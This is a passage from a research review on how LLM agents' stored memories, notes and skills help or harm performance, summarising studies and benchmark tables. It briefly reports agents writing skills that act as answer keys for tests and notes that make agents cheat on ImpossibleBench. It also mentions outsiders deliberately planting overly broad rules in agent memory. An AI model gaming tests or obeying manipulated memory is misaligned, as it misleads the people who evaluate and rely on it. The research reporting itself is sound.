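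The researchers varied only what the agent could add to its memory: nothing, everything, the outputs a language model judged good, or the outputs that matched the known answer. The last option stands in for a careful human reviewer. Xiong and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 that compares three model filters. Ida (2026) lists its results in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a slide deck for a Japanese research seminar. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

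| What the agent adds to its store | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.75 | 40.11 | 71.50 |
| Everything | 13.05 | 32.32 | 59.90 |
| What GPT-4o-mini accepts | 26.19 | 36.92 | 74.00 |
| What GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 32.21 | 40.01 | 68.80 |
| What a specially trained GPT-4.1-mini accepts | 34.66 | 47.37 | 79.50 |
| What matches the known answer | 38.50 | 51.00 | 85.40 |

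All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing. The health-records agent got 13% of its answers right, so most of what it stored was wrong. In the 2025 version, about 2,000 of its 2,411 records must have been wrong by the end.

Filtering by the known answer worked best on every task, but an agent in real use rarely has that answer. On the driving task, two of the three model filters left the agent no better off than adding nothing to memory, and on network attacks the newer GPT-4.1-mini was a worse filter than GPT-4o-mini. Of the model filters, only the one that the researchers had trained on 300 labelled examples beat the fixed store on all three tasks.

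Even a crude filter can help a lot when storing every attempt works badly. In the 2025 version, the health-records filter kept any attempt that the agent declared finished. The agent answered 31.4% of questions correctly, so more than half of the roughly 1,780 records the filter accepted were wrong. That accuracy was still more than double the 13.0% the agent reached when it stored every attempt. The filter probably helped by removing attempts that broke off without an answer, which are useless as examples.

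The revised version adds an artificial task in which the agent predicts numbers from a hidden formula, so the researchers know exactly how wrong each record is. They stored only predictions with an error below a set limit. Tightening the limit from 1.6 to 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 raised the success rate from 63.2% to 65.8%, 67.4% and 71.0%. The success rate was 55.5% when they stored every prediction and 67.5% when they added none, so storing predictions helped only at the strictest limit.

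### How closely agents copy their records

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to *experience-following*, meaning that the more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output. For the health-records agent, they measured how similar the two questions were by comparing numerical encodings, and how similar the two pieces of code were with a plagiarism detector. When the memory grew, both similarities rose together over the run.

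This would explain why a growing store can either help or hurt. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match, and the agent copies close matches more faithfully, so it improves if the records are right and repeats its past mistakes more often if they are wrong. With the driving agent, high similarity went with high success when the store contained only checked records, but with much lower success when it contained all records.

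The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar questions tend to have similar correct answers. The curves also show running averages, so anything that changes during a run would affect both measures. For the driving agent, the 2025 appendix describes output similarity as a comparison with the true path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

A separate test by Xiong and colleagues gives better evidence because it changed only the content of the records. They added random noise to the driving agent's starting records and kept it from adding new ones. Its success rate dropped quickly within 500 tasks.

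### The same records with their errors corrected

Xiong and colleagues ran an error-free control on the driving task to measure how much harm the errors in the store did. For each scene, the control used the same retrieved records as the original run but replaced every stored path with the true one. The scenes, the number of examples and their similarity to the new scene stayed the same, so any difference in success came from errors in the stored paths.

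From early in the run, the agent did better with corrected records than with its own. The gap grew over the run when the agent stored everything or whatever a model accepted, but shrank when it stored only checked paths. By about 2,000 scenes, those checked records worked slightly better than the true paths. Ida suggests this can happen because the "true" path is only what a human driver did, which may not be the best example for the agent. In the artificial task, where the right answer is exact, the agent's own records never worked better than the correct ones.

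The control shows that errors in old records lead to errors in new ones, because the agent gives worse outputs after reading worse records and, when it stores everything, those outputs become records too. But the growing disadvantage doesn't show that the errors multiply. Early in a run, the agent mostly retrieves the correct records it started with, and later it mostly retrieves its own, so it would read more errors over time even if no wrong record ever led to another.

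Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting any record that the agent had retrieved several times if its average result on those tasks was below a threshold. With known answers as the judge, accuracy rose from 38.7% to 42.1% on health records and from 85.4% to 89.6% on network attacks, though it barely changed on driving and fell slightly on the artificial task. In the 2025 version, the same deletion with a language model as the judge cut accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An unreliable judge can cause good records to be deleted as well as bad ones to be stored.

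### Rewriting the notes after every puzzle

If bad records are the only cause of the problem, filtering them out should solve most of it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* (Zhang et al.) tested whether they are the only cause by giving a model correct solutions to consolidate into general notes. Any decline in the notes would then have to come from how the model wrote them.

The main test, ARC-AGI Stream, generates new ARC-AGI-style puzzles. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as taking the largest one or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring the objects or hollowing them out. The agent sees ten examples and writes a program to perform the transformation. A model then reads the correct program and updates the notes, and the agent reads all the notes when it works on later puzzles.

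In the most striking result, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. When a model wrote notes on all 19 solutions in one pass, the agent still solved 18. When the model updated the notes after each puzzle and went through the set ten times, the agent solved only 10, or 52.6%. It failed nine puzzles although its notes came from the correct solutions to those same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives the failure rate as 54% in one sentence, but nine out of 19 is 47%.)

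Zhang and colleagues then repeated the experiment ten times. The agent solved an average of 70.0% of the puzzles with notes written in a single pass and 55.8% with notes updated one puzzle at a time. The gap is too consistent to be luck, and since both sets of notes came from the same solutions, it must come from how the model wrote them. But even with the single-pass notes, the agent no longer solved close to 100% of the puzzles.

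The 100% starting point is also too high. Zhang and colleagues extended the set to 33 puzzles, and GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% of them without notes, or about 19.3 per run. If it had solved the original 19 every time, it would have solved only about 0.3 of the other 14 per run. But it solved each of those 14 at least once in ten runs, which makes at least 1.4 per run, so it must sometimes have failed on the original 19. The paper also says the model solved each of the 33 puzzles at least half the time. If that is right, its average on the original 19 was at most 65%. Part of the apparent fall from 100% to 52.6% therefore comes from choosing puzzles that the model happened to solve.

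Comparing early notes with late ones avoids this problem. Over ten runs on the 33 puzzles, the agent averaged 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. This decline is large compared with the variation between runs, which was about five points.

In other environments, notes often helped at first and then got worse. On WebShop, the score was 0.64 with plans that Agent Workflow Memory wrote from 8 trajectories and 0.20 with plans it wrote from 128, the same as with no plans. The plans from 128 trajectories included the page-turning plan whose removal helped the shopping agent. On ScienceWorld, scores peaked around the 20th update and declined until the 100th.

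A good starting set of notes doesn't prevent the decline. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes from 768 successful trajectories, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times, reading six new summaries each time. An agent running on Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes and 22 with the final ones. It solved 19 with no notes, so the final notes barely helped. Two smaller Qwen models did best after 20 rewrites, solving 35 tasks each, but by the end they solved about as many as they had without notes.

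### How correct solutions become bad notes

Zhang and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The model may group together puzzles that need different solutions, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, or fit its notes too closely to a narrow set of examples.

An entry can do a lot of damage if it omits the condition for using it. For example, after ten rounds on the 19 puzzles, which covered all six ways of selecting objects, GPT-5.4's notes had shrunk to a single entry. Under that entry, the agent should treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out each object inside. These steps correctly solve one kind of puzzle, but the entry doesn't specify which kind.

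The agent then had to solve a puzzle that only required erasing every object of one colour. Without notes, GPT-5.4 wrote a short program that passed all ten tests. With the entry in its context, it followed the entry even though it also had ten worked examples of the right transformation. It wrote a program that looked for a frame, kept only the objects inside it and hollowed those out. There was nothing to keep, so the program produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests.

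Grouping puzzles incorrectly produces memory entries that are wrong for every puzzle. In one entry, the model started with a puzzle about objects inside a frame, then added instructions to look for a matching shape outside the frame and to mark the centre of the object inside. The matching step belongs to a second kind of puzzle and the marking step to a third, and no puzzle in the set combines them.

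The model can tell the kinds of puzzle apart if it has enough time. When Zhang and colleagues let it keep original solutions instead of rewriting them, it collected examples of all six kinds, but only after 71 steps and 568 puzzles. An agent that has to write general notes after every eight puzzles must decide which puzzles belong together long before that. On ALFWorld, notes also worked better when the model wrote them separately for each kind of task.

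Overfitting is a risk when the examples are too similar. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles of one kind, it continued to solve those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Rewriting can also do the opposite and make a note too vague to use. GPT-5-mini rewrote its note 50 times for a puzzle in which the agent had to recolour the largest object. The first version gave "max size" as an example of what to look for, but the last referred to "a derived per-object numeric attribute" without specifying which.

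In ALFWorld, an instruction for one kind of task spread through the memory. After 200 rewrites, 21 of the 38 notes began with a line about always lighting the target with the desk lamp, although only 8 of the 48 test tasks involve a lamp. The repetition also displaced useful advice, such as that an agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside.

Counting votes for rules may not reveal any of this. In a run of ExpeL, the top rule began with 28 votes and gave specific advice on examining one object with another. By the end it had 99 votes, but its advice had become "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which any agent would do anyway. ExpeL keeps a rule's votes when it edits the text, so most of the 99 votes were for advice that was no longer there.

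### Which part of the update does the damage

A model that updates notes can lose information when it first summarises a solution, be misled by notes already in the store, or damage those notes by editing them. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by restricting what the model could see and do as it processed the same 400 puzzles, one at a time. They then measured the share of 50 held-out puzzles that the agent solved.

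| What the model may do at each update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and edit notes (the default) | 43.2% |
| Only add notes | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Write no notes; the agent reads the original solutions | 76.6% |

Without memory, the agent solved 38.6%. Notes raised that by less than five points in the default setting, while keeping the solutions raised it by 38 points.

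Editing caused much of the drop in performance. The default, which differs from the add-and-delete version only in letting the model change existing notes, scored 20.8 points lower. Deletion seems to have helped, since the agent did better when the model could remove notes than when it could only add them.

Hiding the earlier notes also raised the score from 50.0% to 70.0%. We would expect this from error reproduction, because a model can't build on a bad note it isn't shown. But some of the gain may come from having more notes about more puzzles. A model that isn't shown its earlier notes can't check what it has already covered, so it writes far more of them. When it processed eight puzzles at a time, its store had 4.83 times as many entries as the store of a model that was shown its notes. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

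With eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier notes no longer helped. After 200 puzzles, the agent solved 56% with the earlier notes hidden and 58% with them visible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the influence of old notes has less chance to build up over 50 updates than over 400.

The change from code to English may explain nearly all of the remaining gap, between 70.0% and 76.6%, that is attributed to the first summary. The original solutions were computer programs, while the notes were in English. When the agent read the original trajectories in English instead of code, it solved 70.4%, almost the same as with the unseen-notes version.

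The paper gives no measure of variation for the three restricted versions, and one puzzle is worth two points, so the small differences could easily be luck. The differences of around 20 points are more convincing, although their size varied over the run. Allowing edits lowered the score by about 10 points after 100 puzzles and 21 after 200, while hiding the earlier notes raised it by 24 points after 100 puzzles and 16 after 200.

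### Whether long contexts, weak models or poor prompts are to blame

Models sometimes do worse simply because their context is too long. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filling the context with other puzzles, without solutions. Going from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's score from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, though both drops could be due to chance. The test doesn't measure the effect of the first 99,000 tokens. If it is comparable to the main experiment, where GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with no memory, those tokens may have lowered that model's score. But length can't explain the worst failures, because the entry about frames was the only note in the store.

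Performance also declines with better models, although the decline tends to be smaller. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at the highest reasoning setting in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, and gave them full control of their own notes. The table shows how many of 50 puzzles each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 |
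| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 |

All four models peaked by the 128th step and then fell. The peaks exaggerate the fall because each is the highest of several noisy scores, so some decline was likely anyway. It is fairer to compare the first column (no memory) with the last (400 steps of note-taking). Two models ended five puzzles lower, one ended level and Sonnet ended four higher, which took the combined total from 84 puzzles solved to 78. Memory had stopped helping, but there is only weak evidence that it left these models worse off. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, predates the GPT-6 models.

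Zhang and colleagues also found declines in seven published memory systems, including ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet. These figures, too, measure the fall from the best score, which can never be negative, so a decline somewhere in every system is unsurprising. The comparison between models is more informative. On WebShop, all seven systems lost less with Claude Sonnet 5 than with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, and on AppWorld, five of the seven did.

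A poor prompt is a less likely cause, because the single-pass and one-at-a-time notes came from the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues also ran GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, on an agent whose notes had already deteriorated. The agent's score rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt GEPA found made the agent rely less on its notes, telling it to work out the answer from the examples first and to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule".

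### When a growing memory helps

Other agents have improved steadily by accumulating experience. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini attempted 3,500 ALFWorld training tasks and stored every trajectory that succeeded. Its success rate on 134 held-out tasks rose from 73% to 89%. Switching to the larger GPT-4o without any new trajectories gave 88%. The same method raised success from 75% to 79% on database queries and from 55% to 64% on Wordcraft, a game about combining elements.

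This result is consistent with those on deteriorating notes, because the agent never rewrote anything. It kept whole trajectories and, at each decision, retrieved parts of the six most similar ones. ALFWorld also provides an accurate signal of whether a task succeeded, so the agent had the equivalent of Xiong and colleagues' filter by known answers. A bad trajectory could affect only tasks that resembled it, whereas the puzzle agent read all its notes for every puzzle.

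Zhang and colleagues' comparison on ALFWorld supports the first of these explanations. They gave GPT-5.4-mini either summarised past trajectories or notes that a memory system had written from them. Averaged over four repeats, the model succeeded on 51.6% of tasks with no memory and 91.1% with the trajectories. With notes, it succeeded on 75.3% using ACE, 69.1% using Agent Workflow Memory and 57.1% using Dynamic Cheatsheet. The notes still helped here, but much less than the trajectories did. This also fits the finding that agents rely more on past trajectories than on written lessons.

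Consolidating experience into general notes sometimes works better than keeping the full trajectories. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% with ACE given access to correct answers, and 73% with the full set of trajectories. The difference is only three tasks out of 100.

Even a store of successful trajectories contains some errors. Sarukkai and colleagues left out failed attempts because it is hard to tell which steps in a failure were bad, but they found that some successes also included poor decisions. An agent that retrieves one of these trajectories may copy the poor decision and fail. Early trajectories also influenced which ones the agent collected later, so five runs of the same procedure produced stores of noticeably different quality.

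The researchers dealt with this by checking how often the agent succeeded after retrieving each trajectory. For every training task, they kept only the trajectory with the best record across five parallel stores. This raised the success rate on Wordcraft from 64% to 72%, but raised it on ALFWorld only from 89% to 90%. When they also replaced the worst store with a copy of the best at regular intervals, the success rate on ALFWorld reached 93%.

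Accumulating trajectories also has limits. Most of the improvement came from the first quarter of the training tasks, and on ALFWorld the first 100 tasks were enough to reach 84%. Reading the whole store also takes more tokens as it grows. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 400 puzzles with their solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. They accept that agents will eventually need some form of general notes, both to save space and to handle tasks unlike any they have seen. Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent keeps its trajectories and outcomes but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards.

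## Coding benchmarks run with and without written guidance

Coding tasks suit experiments on guidance because automatic tests can check an agent's work. Researchers give an agent the same tasks with no guidance, with guidance written by people and with guidance written by a model, then compare how many tasks it completes and what the runs cost. These benchmarks measure whether guidance helps overall, because they usually add a whole document instead of changing one entry or one kind of entry, as the swap experiments usually did.

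An overall gain can hide losses that share a cause. Suppose a page of rules raises an agent's score from 50 to 55 tasks out of 100. The rules may have fixed five tasks and broken none, or fixed 15 and broken ten. If a single wrong rule broke all ten, deleting it would raise the score to 65. An average over several models or kinds of task hides even more.

### A grid of skill writers and skill users

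Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, measured how often model-written skills make agents worse. Six models attempted training tasks, and five of them also served as writers. Each writer read a model's trajectories, noted up to three patterns in each trajectory, and merged the notes into one skill of at most 3,000 characters. The model that had produced the trajectories then attempted held-out tasks with the skill in its prompt, which described it as an optional aid. With five writers, six models using the skills and five kinds of task, there were 150 combinations.

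The model scored higher with the skill than without it in 112 pairings (75%), lower in 37 (25%) and the same in one. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Tasks | Pairings that got worse | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14 of 30 (47%) | +0.5 | −3.5 | +7.5 |
| SEAL-0 (web search) | 10 of 30 (33%) | +2.3 | −5.7 | +10.7 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 5 of 30 (17%) | +2.9 | −4.3 | +8.1 |
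| SpreadsheetBench | 4 of 30 (13%) | +3.6 | −3.5 | +14.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4 of 30 (13%) | +2.1 | −1.6 | +4.7 |

The 47% for ALFWorld is close to what chance would produce if skills made no difference, since about half of the pairings would then fall below the baseline. The average change was also close to zero. The losses fell mainly on the weaker models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini improved in all ten of their pairings, while the three lowest-scoring models other than GPT-5.4-mini got worse in 12 of 15. But a model's five pairings share one baseline score, so a baseline that was high by chance would make all five look worse.

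The largest loss on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, was about four tasks out of 250. The web search results are harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3.5-9B lost 5.7 points using a skill written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and gained 10.7 using one written by GPT-5.4, although both models wrote their skills from the same trajectories.

When a model used a skill it had written itself, its score rose in 19 of 25 pairings and fell in five. The average gain was 2.4 points, about the same as the average across the whole grid.

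Models that perform tasks well don't always write good skills. GPT-5.4 had the highest baseline score on spreadsheets, but its skills helped the least there, adding 1.7 points on average. Skills written by the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added 5.9 points. Across all five kinds of task, skills written by Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini added 3.1 points each, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.4's and 1.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

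How much a skill helps also depends on the attempts it was drawn from. In a separate test on spreadsheets, a skill drawn from GPT-5.4's attempts raised all six models' scores by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while one drawn from the attempts of Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. Huang and colleagues varied the mix of successful and failed attempts on three kinds of task. Skills drawn only from failures did worst on all three, although on ALFWorld a mix with more failures than successes did best.

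A skill can also give sound advice that the model using it can't carry out. Some skills led Qwen3.5-9B to edit workbooks in place, which preserves their structure better than the model's usual method of reading in the data and rewriting the file. Editing in place required more complicated code, and the model made more mistakes with it.

Reading a skill is a poor way to predict whether it will help. GPT-5.4 compared 151 pairs of skills and picked the more useful one 46.4% of the time, no better than guessing. When the two skills' results differed by at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time. In one pair, the less useful skill contained general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". The more useful one included a warning that a spreadsheet formula written by a program may never be calculated, so the agent should work out the value and write that instead. An admission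 gate that relies on a model's judgement of whether a skill looks good could therefore favour less useful skills.

Accuracy rose to 73.8% when GPT-5.4 judged the skills by whether they explained why agents fail, gave specific steps and ruled out harmful actions. That figure is probably too high, because Huang and colleagues derived these three criteria from skills in the same grid. Giving the criteria to the writers produced better evidence. The resulting skills beat the original ones in all nine combinations of model and task, by 1.55 points on average.

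### Instruction files for code repositories

Many software projects now include an instruction file for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of every task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 SWE-bench tasks and on CtxBench, a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects. The agents worked either with no file or with one their own model had written after exploring the project. On CtxBench, they also worked with the file the project's developers had written. The table gives averages over the four agents.

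| Tasks and file | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, no file | 48.8% | 34.4 | $0.48 |
| SWE-bench, model-written | 48.3% | 36.8 | $0.57 |
| CtxBench, no file | 59.6% | 31.2 | $0.46 |
| CtxBench, model-written | 57.8% | 35.2 | $0.56 |
| CtxBench, developer-written | 62.0% | 34.6 | $0.55 |

Neither the developers' files nor the model-written ones changed the success rate by more than chance could explain, but both reliably raised costs by about a fifth. The success rate was 4.2 percentage points higher with the developers' files than with the model-written ones, which the paper reports as a relative difference of 7%. A gap that large would occur by chance 3.8% of the time.

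Results for individual agents varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 90 CtxBench tasks with model-written files and 101 without them, while GPT-5.2 completed 94 with them and 90 without. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so these differences may be due to chance.

The agents did follow the files. When the file mentioned the package manager uv, they ran it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never ran it. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. An instruction to run a named command is easier to act on than the vague lessons that agents often ignored in the faithfulness experiments.

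Model-written files didn't help, probably because they repeated what the agents could already read in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. Stronger models did not reliably write better files. Files by GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 improved the results of two weaker models by 2% on SWE-bench but worsened them by 3% on CtxBench, compared with files the weaker models had written for themselves.

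These files describe a project as the model found it. They contain no lessons from earlier attempts, so the study can't show what happens when an agent adds such lessons to the file after each task.

### Skills written before or after an attempt

Two studies of self-written skills used mostly the same tasks but reached opposite results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from fields such as finance, office work, science and software engineering, each with one or more skills from human contributors. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 75 of these tasks to test the MUSE-Autoskill agent, which writes, tests and revises its own skills. The table shows average scores in percent.

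| Study | Agent and model | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Li and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |
| Lin and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | 44.8 | 47.5 | 57.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Code, GPT-5.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 | 56.2 |
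| Lin and colleagues | MUSE-Autoskill, GPT-5.5 | 47.0 | 53.4 | 59.7 |

Self-written skills lowered the score of Codex with GPT-5.5 by 11.3 points in one study and raised it by 2.7 in the other. An important difference between the studies is when the agent wrote the skills. In SkillsBench, it read the task and wrote a skill without attempting a solution, and then a fresh session did the task. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the agent did the task first and wrote a skill only if the attempt gave it something usable.

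It isn't clear that bad advice caused most of the drop in SkillsBench scores. Li and colleagues examined 12 trajectories from Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of them the agent never looked at the skills. Unread skills can't have misled the agent, but they shouldn't have lowered the score by 11 points either. Missing runs could account for at most about one point of the drop for Codex and three for Gemini. Claude Code wrote the skills and solved the task in a single run, and in one case writing the skills used up the run before the agent had produced an answer.

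One skill in SkillsBench made an agent fail both attempts at calculating the mass of a scanned object. The agent's skill listed as a "critical gotcha" that the file's coordinates were in millimetres, and included a script to convert them. Both times, the agent ran the script without questioning it and reported a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, though every other step was correct. The human-written skill contained a warning against this assumption. But the file may have been ambiguous, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimetres as well.

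The clearest success of a self-written skill came from an answer key rather than a reusable lesson. The agent had written the skill in the environment where the test would run, and it listed the faulty components and every item the test would check. Claude Code passed every time with this skill and never passed with the human-written one.

Human-written skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and agent software, and all 18 improved. The gains were smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) than in natural science (28.8). Most users will probably see smaller gains, because Li and colleagues picked high-quality skills and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents did substantially worse when they had to choose which skills to load, and worse still when irrelevant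 skills were mixed in.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the human-written skills. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or only four of that task's 54 runs, so many of the 13 declines may be due to chance. Li and colleagues did find plausible causes in the trajectories, such as skills that prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would do. The benchmark's first version gave stronger evidence of harm. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on skills, reports that 16 of 84 tasks got worse in that version, one of them by 39.3 points, and that self-written skills lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. The two versions' results aren't directly comparable, because the models changed and, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains, so did some of the tasks.

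### When self-written skills beat human ones

MUSE-Autoskill wrote usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. On those 47, it scored 85.2% with its own skills, 81.2% with human-written ones and 74.9% with none. The other two agents, Codex and Claude Code, did slightly better with human-written skills, even on the tasks for which they had written their own.

On the full set of 75 tasks, MUSE-Autoskill scored 59.7% with human-written skills and 53.4% with its own. The second score was lower because Lin and colleagues counted each of the 28 tasks without a self-written skill as a zero. The published averages imply that the agent also scored zero on those tasks when it had no skills, so it had no success there to learn from. With human-written skills, it scored about 24% on them.

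Lin and colleagues also tested each skill on the task it came from. A skill written after a success can contain much of the solution, so the 85.2% shows that the agent can record how it solved a task, but not that the record would help with a different one. On their second benchmark, SkillLearnBench, which includes several versions of each task, the same agent scored 43% with no skills, 48% with its own and 72% with human-written ones.

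MUSE-Autoskill's skills helped another agent, Hermes, which scored 59.0% on the 47 tasks without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE-Autoskill's. Codex's skills gave Hermes no overall benefit. Reusing skills can also reduce token use, but doesn't always. MUSE-Autoskill typically used 579,000 tokens per run without its skills and 499,000 with them, while Codex's use rose from 325,000 to 922,000 when it used its own.

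### Written strategies and working code

Good written guidance may not help an agent that can't carry it out. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave agents simple problems in deliberately awkward languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single symbol, and a Befunge-98 program runs in several directions across a grid of characters.

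The strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate code in these languages instead of writing it by hand. When the researchers prohibited this, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the method on to three weaker agents. In one condition, the agents received a written description of the strategy from Opus's trajectories. In the other, they also received a small library of working Python helper code that contained no solved problems. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 80.

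| Agent | Brainfuck: alone | With text | With library | Befunge-98: alone | With text | With library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The text barely helped any of the models, while the library greatly helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini. These two seem to have had the idea of using the tools but lacked the ability to build them. Haiku failed even with the tools provided.

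Code isn't always so much better than text. On the simulated shopping site discussed earlier, an agent did almost as well with text versions of tested functions as with the functions themselves, probably because the agent could easily click through the steps itself. Code should help most where each step is hard to get right.

The library came from stronger agents, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker agent could write one for itself. The library also contained only working code. A faulty helper would put the same error into every program that used it, though an agent that runs its programs before submitting them might notice the error.

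### Moving guidance to another problem in the same repository

A note that helps with one bug may be useless for the next. In *FailForge*, Lv, E and colleagues (2026) tested this while collecting training data for coding models. They gave the model Kimi-K2.6 five attempts at each of 2,401 Python tasks, and it failed all five on 832 of them. For each of these 832 tasks, they prepared a short hint about the specific bug and a skill describing a general way to investigate such problems. The model then got five more attempts.

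The agent solved 14.3% of the 832 tasks with no guidance, 42.3% with hints written for each task and 26.2% with skills written for each task. Lv and colleagues then gave each task the guidance from another failed task in the same repository, with one attempt each. The skills led to 59.3% as many solutions as they had on their own tasks, and the hints to only 20.8% as many. The general skills also produced better training data than the hints, even though they yielded fewer solutions.

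An agent would find it hard to write guidance this good for itself, because the model that wrote the skills had access to the correct solution. A second model rejected skills that gave the solution away, but it missed about 22% of those that human reviewers identified. Skills written without access to the solution produced less useful training data.

The 59.3% probably overstates how well the skills transferred. The model would have solved some of these tasks on another attempt without guidance, and the transfer test didn't measure how many. The test also couldn't have detected much harm from misplaced guidance, because the model had already failed every task five times.

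### Whether any benchmark follows a wrong rule

Most of these comparisons could not detect one wrong rule causing failures on many tasks. In both studies based on SkillsBench, each task has its own skills, so a bad skill for one task can't affect the others. In the grid of writers and users, one skill serves every held-out task of its kind, and an AGENTS.md file serves every task in its repository. A wrong rule could cause failures on many tasks in either setting, but the main results are total scores. Gloaguen and colleagues also broke their scores down by repository and found no significant effect in any, but they didn't count failures that shared a cause. Neither study added to the guidance during testing, whereas a trial of remedies on Terminal-Bench 2 used a growing pool of skills. A higher score also doesn't prove that guidance is good, since some notes make agents more likely to cheat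 on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with tests that contradict the instructions.

Some benchmarks from 2026 come closer. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) pairs 555 coding tasks with 4,869 earlier tasks from the same repositories, labelled by relevance. Memory helped agents find and edit the right code, but it also made them fail tasks they could solve without it, mainly because they reused memory without checking whether it applied to the new task. These failures occurred even when the earlier tasks were related, and tended to be more common when they weren't. This is direct evidence of negative transfer in coding, but the findings concern memory as a whole, not how many tasks a single wrong entry spoils.

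*VibeMemBench* (2026) runs the same agent on the same repository tasks and changes only its memory. According to *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 of its 12 pairings of model and memory system did no better than the same model with memory switched off. That result is a net effect, so it could include gains and losses that cancel out.

A small experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) counted how often agents repeated a mistake. The project contained two interchangeable login modules, and the team had approved only one, a decision that appeared nowhere in the code. Agents that could read a note of the decision from an earlier session never repeated the mistake of using the unapproved module, while agents without the note always did. The experiment used only a correct note, but the same setup could measure how reliably agents reproduce a stored error if the note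 named the wrong module.

Following an error over time also requires tasks in a realistic order. The benchmark *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) orders each project's SWE-bench tasks by date and measures how work on some tasks affects performance on others. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes this benchmark but still lists it as an open problem to trace and isolate a bad coding practice that an agent has stored as a fix.

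## Experiments in which a sensible note is applied too widely

An agent can store a good practice and still do harm by applying it to the wrong task. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Memory Trap* with notes that agents wrote after ordinary requests, such as deleting an old file without further questions, being gentle with an upset user, or repairing an outdated test. Each note recorded behaviour that was right in the harmless session it came from. The agents then followed the notes on tasks where the same behaviour was dangerous or wrong.

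Nobody in these experiments tries to mislead the agent, but *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) showed that outsiders can deliberately induce overly broad rules through experiences that are correct but unrepresentative.

### Overgeneralising when writing and when acting

Liang and colleagues define scope formally with three sets. H is the history of the original session, m is the memory the agent keeps from it, and π is the agent that later reads m.

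- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the lesson of the session is warranted.
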